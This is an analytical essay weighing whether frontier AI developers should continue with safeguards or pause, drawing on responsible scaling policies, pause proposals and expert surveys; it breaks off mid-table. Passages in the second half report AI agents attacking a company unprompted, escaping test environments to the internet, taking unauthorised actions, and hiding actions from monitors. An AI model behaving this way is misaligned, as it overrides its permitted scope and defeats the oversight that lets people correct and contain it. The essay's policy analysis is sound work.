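An evaluator can tell a deserved success from a lucky one by asking whether the accelerators' defence would also have held up after a takeover. They knew the same things when they chose in both branches, so a safe transition cannot give them grounds for their choice that they would have lacked after a takeover. Their later actions also count, because Hansson judges the whole branch. The safe transition was partly their doing if they built up a lead and then stopped for six months when tests gave a bad result, but not if they ignored the result and the system happened to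 be harmless.

Aschenbrenner already judges the Cold War this way. He writes that surviving it "involved too much luck", and he does not treat survival as proof that the nuclear powers took acceptable risks. By the same standard, a safe transition to advanced AI would not prove that racing had been right.

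## The case for continuing with safeguards

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI call AI dangerous and build it anyway, whereas Trump says its worst dangers "won't happen". In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and at an Axios conference in September 2025 he said 25 per cent. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined him in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has since warned that AI could become "a danger to people" if AI systems came to improve themselves without enough safeguards.

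Amodei's figures are personal judgments, and they cover misuse by people as well as misaligned takeover. They also assume that Anthropic carries on, so they do not show how much the danger would change if it stopped. But anyone who puts the danger that high cannot use the factory owner's defence that a fire was unlikely. Developers usually argue instead that the world would be no safer, and perhaps less safe, without them.

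### Why a careful developer stays

On this view, a careful developer has to be at the frontier to study the most capable systems while they are new, set standards that competitors feel pressure to match, and show governments what the systems can do. If it withdrew, less careful developers would take the lead.

Anthropic tried to put this into practice in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required specific safeguards if a model reached a certain dangerous ability. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version and assessed how well the earlier ones had worked.

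The policy led to better safeguards. To comply with it, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's third version, doubts that the company would otherwise have made its models so hard to misuse in this way. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort, and he does not put this danger among those with the very highest stakes.

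OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. This is good evidence that a frontier developer can influence others, but weaker evidence that this influence makes takeover less likely. As Karnofsky concedes, no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

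Informing governments went worst. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous level of ability would be a clear signal for everyone to act, but it found what it calls a zone of ambiguity. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies ended. Studying real systems is supposed to be a main advantage of staying at the frontier, but here models advanced so quickly that the studies were less useful.

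### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company removed that wording in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The reason it gave was a collective action problem, in which no single developer can bring about the result they all need. According to the policy, if one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would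 also lose its ability to do safety research.

But the least careful developers may set the pace even if the careful one stays. A company that has to remain near the frontier to have any influence must release models about as fast as its competitors, which limits how long it can test them.

Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would reach abilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against theft by states. He saw no way to achieve that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the relevant thresholds, since crossing one could have forced Anthropic to stop. He also thought that a company pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would look "deluded and over-alarmist"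 and encourage its competitors. He thinks pausing alone could be right in other circumstances, but does not want to promise it in advance.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge had an escape clause. At first Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on it could also loosen them if a competitor was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent safeguards. Even so, many people thought the pledge was binding. A commenter on Karnofsky's post at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, writes that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that it was. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

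Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish a list of safety goals, against which it will grade itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. The policy therefore still provides for stopping, but mainly when Anthropic would not lose its place at the frontier.

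OpenAI has moved towards requiring a safety case before it proceeds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines include isolating models in secure test environments, monitoring them continuously, and pausing a run automatically when something goes wrong. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

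By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, among other new processes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a model that has been in training, and another before its public release. The company relies heavily on isolation during training because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". This is a sensible way to treat a system one does not trust, but it makes the argument for safety depend on isolation that a more capable model will be better at escaping.

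### Support from people who doubt a takeover

Some people favour continuing because they think the danger of takeover is overstated. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

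They also reject using expected utility to settle AI policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is close to Hansson's search for an option that one could defend in every branch.

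They recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever later goes wrong. Early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting and stronger defences against cyberattacks would be useful whether or not superintelligence is near. Licences to build powerful AI or bans on open-weight models would be useful only under some forecasts and harmful under others, because they would leave a few companies in control and everybody dependent on the same few models. A Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls such restrictions brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

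The argument is a good one for measures such as early warning systems, which a government could adopt under any of the options, including a joint pause. It is weaker as a case for continuing to build more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging competition through open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody could change course after a sudden takeover. Calling the risk speculative does not remove it. It would have been foolish to treat the asteroid as harmless before the measurements came in, and a developer who could find out whether a risk is real has a reason to do so before going further.

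They are confident partly because they expect organisations to trust a system with important tasks only after it has done well on minor ones, which would expose a badly misaligned system early. That may well hold for hospitals and banks, but an AI company can give a new model internal work within days, and that work might let the model influence how its successors are trained. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a category for sabotage by models used in this way.

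Narayanan and Kapoor also do not support the claim that safety depends on having careful developers. They think that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be a brittle defence against misuse, because a request often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. They would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and in checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. If they are right, which company leads matters less than Anthropic supposes.

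### "Someone worse would have built it"

Developers who defend their work by saying that others would do it anyway, often called the replaceability argument, need their involvement to make the danger smaller than it would otherwise be. A hired killer cannot excuse a murder by saying that the client would have found somebody else. But suppose a drunk man is about to drive a bus with bad brakes, and a sober passenger takes the wheel. If the bus then crashes, she can fairly say that the danger would have been greater without her.

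That requires that others would have carried on and done at least as much harm. In a June 2026 report quoted in Hahn's *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Anthropic wrote that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". That is plausible, but it leaves open who would take the lead. If Anthropic withdrew, its customers and researchers might go to the most reckless company or to the second most careful one, and the defence is much stronger in the first case.

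The developer's presence must also lower the total risk. Suppose there are five developers, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a takeover. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent. If one withdraws and the other four behave as before, the total falls to 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 per cent. But if standards slip without the fifth developer, and the risk from each of the others rises to 6 per cent, the total becomes 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22 per cent. The total stays the same if the risk from each of the others rises to about 5 per cent. A developer that stays is therefore counting on its influence to reduce the risk from the others by more than its own systems add.

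A careful developer can also add to the danger in ways the example leaves out. It may speed up the competition, or another country may steal its models. Anthropic itself cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that security good enough to stop the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

Finally, the developer must have tried restraint, just as the sober passenger should have tried to stop the bus before she drove it. This condition matters most when every developer uses the defence. In the example, all five could truthfully say that withdrawing alone would raise the risk from 18 to 22 per cent. Yet if all five stopped, none would cause a takeover. So each developer has a sound defence against the charge that it should have stopped alone, but not against the charge that they should have stopped together. Some of their claims may also be incompatible. Anthropic broadly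 expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and if its competitors expect the same of themselves, at most one developer is right.

Karnofsky doubts that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, only governments could bring about a general stop, because Anthropic's example would not be enough. He declines to name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If only regulation can solve the problem, a developer that relies on this defence has a duty to press for it. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less of this than it should have been by its own reasoning.

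The record has improved since then. By the end of November Amodei had proposed laws on the pace of frontier development, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called for common standards under which careful companies would not fall behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Restraint by one company also lets another show that it meant what it said. When OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested that Anthropic, which then had a clear lead, hold back its next top models until about the end of the year unless somebody caught up. If a developer that is ahead refuses such a delay, it cannot claim that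 competition forced it to continue.

### Looking back from a takeover by one's own model

Suppose that a developer continued with safeguards in 2026, and some years later its own model took lasting control. Its directors could say that a competitor's model would probably have done the same, and Hansson's method allows them to cite the branches in which that happened. But they would have to show that they had good grounds for believing this in 2026, when they also had a strong motive to believe it. Hahn notes that Anthropic confidentially filed to go public only days before it called for a global pause in June.

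Anthropic's 2026 policy includes something like a checklist for this defence, covering roughly the points on which the directors would later have to answer. If the company judges that the industry's overall risk is high, and justifies continuing partly by the risk that others pose anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. However, the policy requires an outside review only for extremely capable models, and only if the company has removed important information from the report's public version.

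The directors would surely also say that they had warned everyone. Whether this helps them depends on what they are compared with. Publishing a danger adds nothing to what a developer knows, so a company that knew the same things and kept quiet would be at least as much at fault for building the model, and also at fault for hiding the danger. Publication makes the knowledge easier to prove, but under the information constraint the knowledge counts against the developer whether or not anyone can prove it. The candid developer therefore has a lower degree of unacceptability than a silent competitor.

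Candour helps a developer's case much less when the comparison is with a developer that stopped. A factory owner who tells the neighbours that his plant may explode has not obtained their consent, especially if they cannot move away. His warning helps his case most if it gives them a real chance to stop him, so the content of an AI developer's warning matters too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed in 2023 that a developer which kept going because others would not stop should tell its staff, its board and the authorities plainly that its work was no longer safe. A government could act on that statement more easily than on a general remark about extinction. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, would now soften the language, because he expects a long period in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

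The directors would find their decision hardest to defend if a takeover happened during that period. They could truthfully say that nobody had shown the danger to be high. But they would have to admit that they could not show it to be low and had gone ahead without the consent of the people who would bear the consequences. Hansson would refuse such terms if someone wanted to point a revolver at his head, even after he had checked the gun himself.

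## The case for pausing

A developer that cannot show its next model to be safe can delay building it. If the danger later proves small, the developer can resume, whereas nobody could undo a misaligned takeover. During the pause, researchers could work on controlling such systems, the public could decide whether it wanted them, and governments could seek an agreement. This is the main argument for pausing, and its strength depends greatly on the kind of pause.

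### What people have proposed to stop

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, made the idea of a pause famous with an open letter in March 2023, and organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for an international halt on the grounds that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. PauseAI, the campaign group that published *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, wants an open-ended pause under a treaty.

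Two proposals from late 2026 come from people closer to the industry. In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown that would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei does not go far enough (*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would stop | What would stop | What would end it |
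|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories everywhere | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time, after at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All countries, by agreement | Development of ever more capable AI | No fixed date |
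| PauseAI | All countries, by treaty | The largest general models | Broad consensus that people know how to build them safely |
| Lifland | The United States, then China too if talks succeed | AI research and development | A deal to go slowly, or the failure of talks |
| Amodei | Developers in democracies, then others if possible | Nothing outright, but progress slows | Enough time to make each model safe, as outside evaluators confirm |

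The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid the least in the near term. A developer could sign it and immediately start training its next model, as long as it did not expect that model to be superintelligent. PauseAI's proposal would stop that training run, because it covers any general model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or seems likely to outperform GPT-4. Models far better than GPT-4 are now in everyday use, so the last limit would halt almost all development of general-purpose AI.

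Amodei does not want a pause. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a July 2026 open letter of that name. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under his September plan, developers in democracies would agree on limits, which would need an exemption from American antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The plan would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei compares that limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thinks it is just about possible. Infobae remarks that the one step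 Anthropic promised to take alone, giving outside evaluators free access to its offices, lets others watch the company but does not slow it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to proposing a joint pause on 22 November. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and not exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. They would all have to wait if their models reached the limit before they met that standard.

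### What developers stopped in 2026

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had stopped some training for two weeks. It kept many jobs involving its Astra models paused for longer, until it could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

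Anthropic had similar trouble. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because of a misconfigured test, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test. The company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

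More is public about OpenAI's 11-day September pause, which followed a model's escape to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, and they succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents could not "trivially exploit" any of these routes while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

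So even a short pause can be useful, since those flaws might have stayed open if training had continued. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that the two organisations had not verified this. The 11 days also went mostly into better containment, so they are little evidence that a pause of that length can make a model less likely to try to escape.

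Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January is harder for outsiders to assess. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The post still argues that Anthropic moved something, because its stock market prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic has used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

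Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. In Lifland's forecasting model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because six weeks can be a lot to lose to a competitor yet do little to postpone the danger if the company's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. Lifland expects a longer delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next. He estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

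These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, but they make it doubtful that pausing training alone would gain much time, however long the pause lasts. Anthropic's training run had not yet begun in early December, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

### Can one undo a pause?

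The argument that a pause, unlike a takeover, can end is partly right. A government can lift a pause, but it cannot bring back what people lost during it. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and ending a delay does nothing for people who died during it. Nor does it restore a country's lead if a rival has overtaken it and become dominant.

Continuing is also reversible for a while, since a developer that continues today can stop next month unless something irreversible has happened by then. The chooser therefore has to compare how likely each option makes irreversible harms, and how bad those harms are.

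The asymmetry is fairly strong when we compare a takeover with the loss of benefits. People who die waiting for a cure have lost everything they had, but the survivors can still change course, and a takeover could deprive everyone of that chance. The asymmetry is much weaker when we compare a takeover with adversary dominance, because a dictatorship with overwhelming AI might last as long as a takeover would. We can count on being able to start again after a pause only if nobody else will have built such AI by then.

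PauseAI argues for an early pause by citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to treat an uncertain deadline as if it were the earliest one possible. This advice favours stopping now if the deadline is the arrival of AI systems that nobody can control, but it favours hurrying if the deadline is the day when a rival might gain dominance.

The case for a pause also depends on what people would accomplish during it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of taking over once they reach a certain level of ability. If a pause delays that level by two years and nobody learns anything in the meantime, the chance is still 10 per cent. If research during those two years lowers it to 6 per cent, the pause has cut the risk of takeover by four percentage points, which the chooser can weigh against any increase in other dangers. On the earlier assumption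 that takeover is five times as bad as dominance, and counting only those two harms, the pause would be worth it if it raised the chance of dominance by less than 20 points. If the two are equally bad, the limit is four points.

The case for pausing also depends on how long the pause lasts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. An 11-day pause hardly affects that lead, but an extra year or two would erase it unless China also slowed down or the lead grew. Amodei hopes to enlarge the lead. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US, and he supports keeping advanced chips from China, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the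 American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

### Practical objections

A 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum covered many of the practical objections to a pause. Most still apply, though some now have better answers.

**Others would carry on.** PauseAI accepts that if one country stopped, a less cooperative one might build AGI first, and that this would probably turn out badly. It therefore asks for a treaty, with economic sanctions for countries that break it and, in extreme cases, military force. A pause would also give less careful companies time to catch up with the present leaders, who at least talk about safety. PauseAI replies that this would matter only if the pause ended on a fixed date, whereas under its proposal nobody could resume until safe development was possible. But if the pause collapsed before then, more companies might be ready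 to race than before it began.

PauseAI also admits that politicians are unlikely to enact exactly what it asks for, and that a national pause or a badly enforced treaty could be worse than no pause. It proposes to reduce this danger by being clear and consistent about what it wants. That may not be enough, since a legislature can respond to a clear demand for a treaty by passing a national ban, which is easier. Anyone campaigning for a pause ought to look back from that outcome as well as from the one in which the campaign succeeds.

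**Computing power would pile up.** Chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful models when it ended. People in the field call this stored-up capacity a hardware overhang. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, who calculates that if the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. At the same rate, a two-year pause would bring a much smaller increase of about 70 per cent, not counting any new data centres that companies built in the meantime.

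Better methods could matter more than better chips. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved roughly every nine months. If language models improved at that rate and research on methods continued through a two-year pause, developers would need only about a sixth of the computing power for the same result when the pause ended. PauseAI would therefore also stop relevant work on chips and methods, but it concedes that software is much harder to trace than hardware. A government could also lift a pause in stages, letting developers use only a little more computing power each year, but it would still have to enforce those limits against companies that already owned the chips.

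**Safety research would stall.** Amodei used to find this objection convincing. He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world well enough for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Slowing down to study them, he writes, would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now regards current models as an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research. Recent incidents support his view that there is plenty to learn from existing models. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cybersecurity incidents, and it has since written new tests for that behaviour.

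However, researchers may eventually run out of useful models to study. If the models of 2023 now look primitive, those of 2026 may look primitive by 2029, and a long pause would leave researchers with nothing newer. PauseAI would let an authority approve training runs if developers could assure their safety. This exception is sensible, but it requires someone who can tell a safe training run from a dangerous one, and much of the research is meant to find out how to do that.

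**The pause would never end.** After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down some of its nuclear reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a policy of closing all of them. Biologists, by contrast, soon lifted the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that they had adopted in 1974. One contributor to the 2023 debate expected an AI pause to become permanent by default, as Germany's suspension did. If the main worry is that an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, a developer may be unable to prove for decades that its system is safe. The same contributor feared that a long pause would eventually require something like a global police state, because the cost of training dangerous models would keep falling until small groups could afford it.

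PauseAI's answer is to state in advance when development should resume, but it gives two different conditions. One is a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, and the other is that "provably safe" AI has become possible. Engineers agree that modern bridges are safe without proof that none will ever fall down, so the first condition could be met long before the second, if the second ever is. Hahn made a related complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 call for a global pause. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs conditions for lifting it but gave none, and Hahn calls such a pause "merely a deferral". Pachocki's proposal is better in this respect, if developers can agree on the milestone.

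### When a rival has won

In one possible future, an American president stops frontier development in the United States in early 2027 and China does not follow. Some years later, China's government uses advanced AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. The president's best defence would rest on a plan like Lifland's, which involves pausing quickly to show China that America is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, America would resume development, going as slowly as it could without losing.

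She could then say that her advisers had told her, with good evidence, that the systems American companies were about to build might escape control, and that more testing would not settle the question in time. She could add that America was far enough ahead to stop for a few months, that no agreement was likely while it was still racing, and that she had arranged for development to restart if China refused. She could also mention the branches in which China did respond, just as the owner of the silent fire alarm may mention the fires that never broke out.

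Part of this defence is good. A pause shorter than the lead does not by itself give up the lead, and if American companies resumed while still ahead, something other than the pause may have decided the outcome. She would find it harder to show that she had reason to expect a response from China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". That is discouraging, but the proposal would also have kept chips from China, so its dismissal is weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat an actual American pause with an offer attached.

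The pause is probably hardest to defend from a viewpoint a little before the rival's victory, when the talks had failed and America should have resumed development but did not. By then voters might have grown used to the pause, or the people who knew how to train frontier models might have left for other work. If the president could have foreseen this in 2027 and made no provision for it, her plan to restart was inadequate. An open-ended pause by one country, with no arrangement for ending it if others carried on, would be considerably more unacceptable, and even PauseAI does not defend one.

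A single company that paused would be less to blame in this branch. If Anthropic had stopped alone in 2026, OpenAI and Google would still have been competing with Chinese developers, so its absence would hardly explain China's victory. Its pause would be harder to defend in the branch where a less careful American competitor took its place and lost control of a model. Anthropic could reply that it had refused to endanger people itself. That defence is strong for someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but weak for someone who looks only at the total risk.

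### When a partner has cheated

In the other branch, the United States and China agree to stop, inspectors check the large data centres, and one side secretly trains a model somewhere else. That side may gain dominance, or it may lose control of a system that no outsider has examined.

The state that kept its word could argue that the alternative was worse. Without the agreement, its rival would have built the same systems openly, with all its chips and its best researchers. A secret programme has to be smaller or better hidden, and is likely to be slower. If the agreement delayed the rival by three years and the honest side used that time for research, the rival's cheating at the end doesn't prove that signing was wrong. This makes a joint pause easier to defend than pausing alone, which leaves the rival free to continue at full speed from the start.

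For this to succeed, the state must have had good grounds for trusting the checks. PauseAI thinks that training a frontier model is hard to hide, since it takes special buildings and vast amounts of electricity, and that America and its allies control the supply of chips. But Anthropic's June report, which Hahn quotes, says AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A government that heard both opinions and signed without having anyone test which was right would find it hard to complain later that it had been deceived. Hahn adds that arms control worked by limiting weapons and never tried to stop physics research, so its record supports a research pause less than people tend to assume.

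The honest side would also have to explain how well it had prepared for the other side to cheat. It could have kept its chips and expert staff ready to resume development within weeks of discovering a violation. That would have protected it and might have deterred the other side. But if both sides stay ready to resume, either can quickly break the pause, and each has reason to suspect that the other plans to do so. Dismantling the capacity to develop frontier AI makes a pause more stable while everyone complies, but it leaves the honest side worse off if someone cheats.

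Enforcing a pause could also end badly. If the treaty partners bomb a data centre because they believe it is illegal, and a war follows, people looking back will want to know how good the intelligence was and whether anyone had considered the risk of such a war when the partners signed the treaty. Anyone who supports a treaty backed by force should be ready to defend that choice in hindsight, even if this happened.

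### Waiting to know more

Much of the case for pausing is that we would know more later. Hansson's *Fallacies of risk* (2004) lists ten common mistakes in public arguments about risk, and one of them, the delay fallacy, seems at first to count against pausing. The fallacy is to conclude from "If we wait we will know more about X" that we should not decide about X now. Hansson objects that the problem may get worse while nobody acts, so an early decision on incomplete information can be better than a well-informed one that comes too late. He considers this one of the most dangerous fallacies of risk, because the premise is true at every stage and people can almost always use it to prevent action that would reduce a risk.

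The mistake Hansson describes is postponing a precaution. In the AI debate, people make it when they want governments to leave developers alone until the next generation of models has shown how serious the danger is. The models keep getting more powerful while everyone waits. Starting a pause avoids this mistake because it means acting before the evidence is complete, which Hansson says we must sometimes do. In the same article, he rejects the demand for scientific proof that something is dangerous before anyone restricts it.

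But Curry (2013), a climate scientist who reproduced parts of the article, observes that each of the fallacies has a converse. Here the converse applies to ending a pause. The claim "If we wait another year we will know more about alignment" will be as true in 2038 as in 2028. Meanwhile a rival may be catching up and patients may be dying, so waiting can do harm even though no new model is being trained. Hansson also warns that research cannot settle some questions in the short or medium run, and that new results often raise new doubts. Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory trial on biological risk is an example from AI.

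A government could guard against this by writing down at the start which questions it expects the pause to answer, and by setting a date to decide with whatever answers it has. It could extend the pause on that date, but anyone who wanted another year would have to say what they expected to learn and why that was worth the wait.

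## What developers could know about losing control of AI

If an AI system takes lasting control, the people who built it will have to defend their decision by what they could have known when they made it, which depends heavily on the date. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. By December 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of real companies. If one developer decided to carry on in March 2023 and another in December 2026, and both looked back after a takeover in 2030, the same choice may have been much harder to justify in 2026.

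### The evidence in March 2023

The broadest evidence of expert opinion at that time was the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part. One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

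Another group gave a median probability of 10 per cent that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster; people might also use AI to make a plague. AI Impacts suggests that the groups may have differed by chance, or that people find a specific story more convincing than a general one.

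The question about control comes closest to asking about misaligned takeover. A developer in 2023 could conclude from the answers that many researchers took the danger seriously, but could not tell whether its probability was 10, 5 or 2 per cent. Researchers also disagreed widely. When AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, 48 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave it none.

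Respondents also read Stuart Russell's argument that such systems might be dangerous because any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". About 58 per cent thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But only 27 per cent thought it was more valuable to work on at the time than other AI problems, and 40 per cent thought it was less valuable. Respondents may have thought there was plenty of time, since their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2059.

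A developer that trained a somewhat better model in the spring of 2023 had a fairly good defence. It could say that experts thought the danger was real but distant, and that the models of the day could do little without people. The defence is weaker for a company that meant to keep going until it had built AGI. Many experts already considered the later stages of that plan dangerous, and the company could not judge each model as if no other would follow. It also knew, or could easily have found out, that 69 per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority.

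### What the later surveys changed

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and December 2024, but published the latest results only in September 2026. For that edition it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

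| When AI Impacts asked | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task |
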